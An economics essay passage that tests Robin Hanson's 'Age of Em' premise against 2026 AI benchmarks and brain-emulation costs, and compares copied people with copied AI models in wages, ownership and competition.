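Rules about copying would matter much less if employers had no use for copied people. Hanson's 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, is about a future in which uploads arrive before human-level AI. Hanson assumed that designing an intelligent system from scratch would be one of the hardest tasks engineers ever face, so computers would match the brain's raw power well before anyone could program them to match its abilities. In a footnote, he called this his impression after nine years of AI research and acknowledged that many researchers disagreed. In *The Age of Em*, he judges from the field's past progress that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive.

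### Why the order matters

If a copy of the contract lawyer costs $1,000 a year to run and an AI system does the same work for $800, she loses the job even if she charges only her running costs. She could keep it only by doing 25 percent more work than the AI, but Hanson expects the best human at a task to lead the second-best by about 3 percent. Lenders would stop paying for copies of her, and her clan would disappear from that trade.

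Like the human cook in the earlier example, she might find other work through comparative advantage and still not earn enough to live on. The owner of her computer would also make more money by running the AI on it instead.

AI that does only part of a job could instead raise demand for the human minds that do the rest. Suppose software takes over nine tenths of a lawyer's work at almost no cost, and the price of a contract falls to a tenth. If clients buy 2 percent more contracts for each 1 percent drop in price, they buy 100 times as many. Each contract needs a tenth as much of the lawyer's time, so total demand for her time rises tenfold. That demand disappears once software can do the last tenth too. Hanson's scenario can therefore include very capable software, as long as important tasks remain that only a human mind can do at a competitive price.

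Hanson wrote in his essay that the upload era would end when human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs. He compared having loyal AIs at that level to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave hardly any reason to work except for pleasure. Even small details of his book depend on AI staying behind emulation. He expects few intelligent artificial characters in emulations' virtual worlds, for instance, because running them would usually cost too much.

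### The two technologies in late 2026

AI is now far ahead of brain emulation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

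The Remote Labor Index is closer to Hanson's question because it uses real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video animation. Human reviewers judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best score rose from 2.5 percent when the index began in October 2025 to 16.1 percent by July 2026, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026). In November the AI company Anthropic released a model that scores 41.3 percent, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

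These models still can't replace every worker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six of them on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, staff at the evaluation group METR found none of the designs useful.

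Hanson's condition applies on the day emulations arrive, which is a long way off, so a defender of his premise can't rely on 41.3 percent still being less than halfway.

The most advanced emulations are of insects. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a software model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walks, turns and grooms its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model can't form memories because it has no rules for changing the connections between neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, argues that an emulation with frozen connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not longer. Even a spur copied for a two-hour plumbing job would need to form new memories to do the work.

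A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Mapping all its synapses is far beyond what is technically or economically feasible now, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, which describes a review of the field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from $16,500 for the first worm. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would still mean $86 billion for a human brain.

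According to the forum post, a more promising technique swells brain tissue until ordinary microscopes can make out the synapses, and an optimised version might scan a human brain for about $4 billion. Hanson's estimate that wages would fall to within a factor of four of hardware costs assumes 1,000 scanned people, who would cost $4 trillion to scan at that price. Investors would probably stop funding scans long before that. This would favour a few early originals, as Hanson argued in 1994, but would also leave them with fewer competitors to push their pay down.

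Running an emulation would be expensive too. By the post's estimate, one emulation at human speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 20,000 as a central figure. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The same money would buy a billion tokens of output from Claude Fable 5.2, or very roughly 750 million words, at the price given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If computing prices halve every two years, as in Hanson's growth example, the emulation's cost would take about 22 years to fall to $20 an hour, and AI would also get cheaper over the same period.

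Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. AI might speed up their work a great deal, but according to the forum post, the first human emulation would probably take at least another year even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow. Researchers would still have to learn how neurons change over hours and days, test the whole process on mice and then scan a human brain.

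If AI arrived first, emulations would enter an economy that already had AI workers. People might still want them, perhaps to live longer or to preserve a record of human values, but most emulations would have to live on savings or gifts. Hanson expected emulation to come before AI, which now looks very unlikely. Without that order, his forecast that copied humans would do most of the work loses its main support.

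### Hanson's timetable

Hanson has expected AI to take much longer. In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, recorded after language models had appeared, he discussed full human-level AI arriving in 60 to 90 years. He also argued that chess and routine benchmarks are poor guides to AI's economic effects, and that automation has grown steadily while computing power has grown exponentially. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting the economy to start doubling every few months or faster sometime in the next few centuries.

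Even on these dates, human-level AI might easily come first, since it would arrive in 60 to 90 years and Hanson's guess for emulation is roughly a century. His book's premise is that AI will be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive, which is a much stronger condition than AI arriving slightly later.

Hanson's warning about benchmarks has some merit, since the models that failed to meet Epoch AI's employee standard included the top two on its capabilities index. The Remote Labor Index is harder to dismiss this way because it consists of jobs that clients paid people to do. A sixteenfold rise in about a year also looks nothing like steady automation. Hanson was still presenting the emulation scenario in 2026. It has fared badly as a forecast of the next economy, though he can reasonably defend it as an account of what would follow from cheap emulations.

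### Copies of a model and copies of a person

Caplan thought the order of arrival would matter less than Hanson supposed. On Econlib, he predicted that the difference between emulations and general AI would be "modest" in practice, because people would choose robot-like humans to emulate. He also expected humans to stay in charge of politics and business as long as AIs were psychologically like robots. If he is right, a copied accountant and an AI accountant would seem much the same to an employer. But Hanson's argument about clans also depends on where the workers come from and who owns them.

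Hanson's argument about cheap copying applies almost unchanged to artificial intelligence. A company with a trained model and enough hardware can run another copy of it, and Hanson's growth model covers any machine that can do a person's job. The wage argument becomes simpler because today's AI models have no reservation wage. The price of their work therefore depends on hardware, training and competition between suppliers.

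Hanson's rule that cost rises in proportion to speed also roughly holds for AI. Anthropic offers a mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

Artificial intelligence would also benefit from spreading training over many copies, and this could concentrate work further than it would among emulations. Different clans would tend to lead different trades, but a developer can train one model for many trades. In Anthropic's published comparison, Fable 5.2 leads on tests of simulated robotics, chart reading and freelance projects, though another model scores slightly higher on one measure of knowledge work. Fable 5.2's score on the freelance projects is almost twice that of the next-best model, a far bigger gap than the 3 percent Hanson expects between the two best humans.

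But such leads may not last long. The record on that index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in just over a year, so each leading model soon had a better successor. A developer can replace its whole model and keep its customers, whereas a clan can retrain its copies but can't give them a different original. If a few names came to dominate AI work, they would probably be company names, with each company selling a series of different minds.

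An AI copy that handles one task and stops resembles a spur. In 2016 a reader on Econlib suggested that an employer could switch on an emulated chef, get a recipe and switch him off. Hanson replied that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. An AI copy that starts afresh for each task also lacks this knowledge unless someone gives it notes from earlier work.

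Hanson predicts emulations' habits from those of successful humans because emulations would be selected from existing people. AI models would not be, so there is little reason to expect the same habits in them. He told the journalist Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that people who write programs directly can encode their desires explicitly, whereas emulations inherit theirs. Developers have less control over today's models, because they shape behaviour through training and then test the result. But training, unlike exact copying, can still produce a character that no human has.

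In his essay, Hanson used consent to defend low pay. He argued that people who copied themselves at low wages must prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children. An AI model has no earlier life in which it could have agreed to its terms, so this defence doesn't apply to it. If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, their developers would need some other reason to think the arrangement fair.

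Ownership makes the biggest difference to who gains. Hanson's clans can bargain and save for themselves, whereas an AI developer owns its model and decides who can use it. Anthropic, for example, sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and as Mythos, which is for approved organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Anthropic sets the price and terms of both. The surplus that a clan would have kept goes to the company and its investors.

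An emulated accountant could defect from her clan, rent hardware and work for less. An AI copy without property or legal standing can't openly undercut its owner, so rival developers would have to push prices down. In the simple model used earlier for clans, three equally good developers would charge about 20 percent above the cost of running a copy. They would also have to recover the cost of training, which could keep many competitors out.

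Humans who depend on wages would face much the same problem whichever technology arrived first. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson recommends diversifying or saving more to prepare for either.
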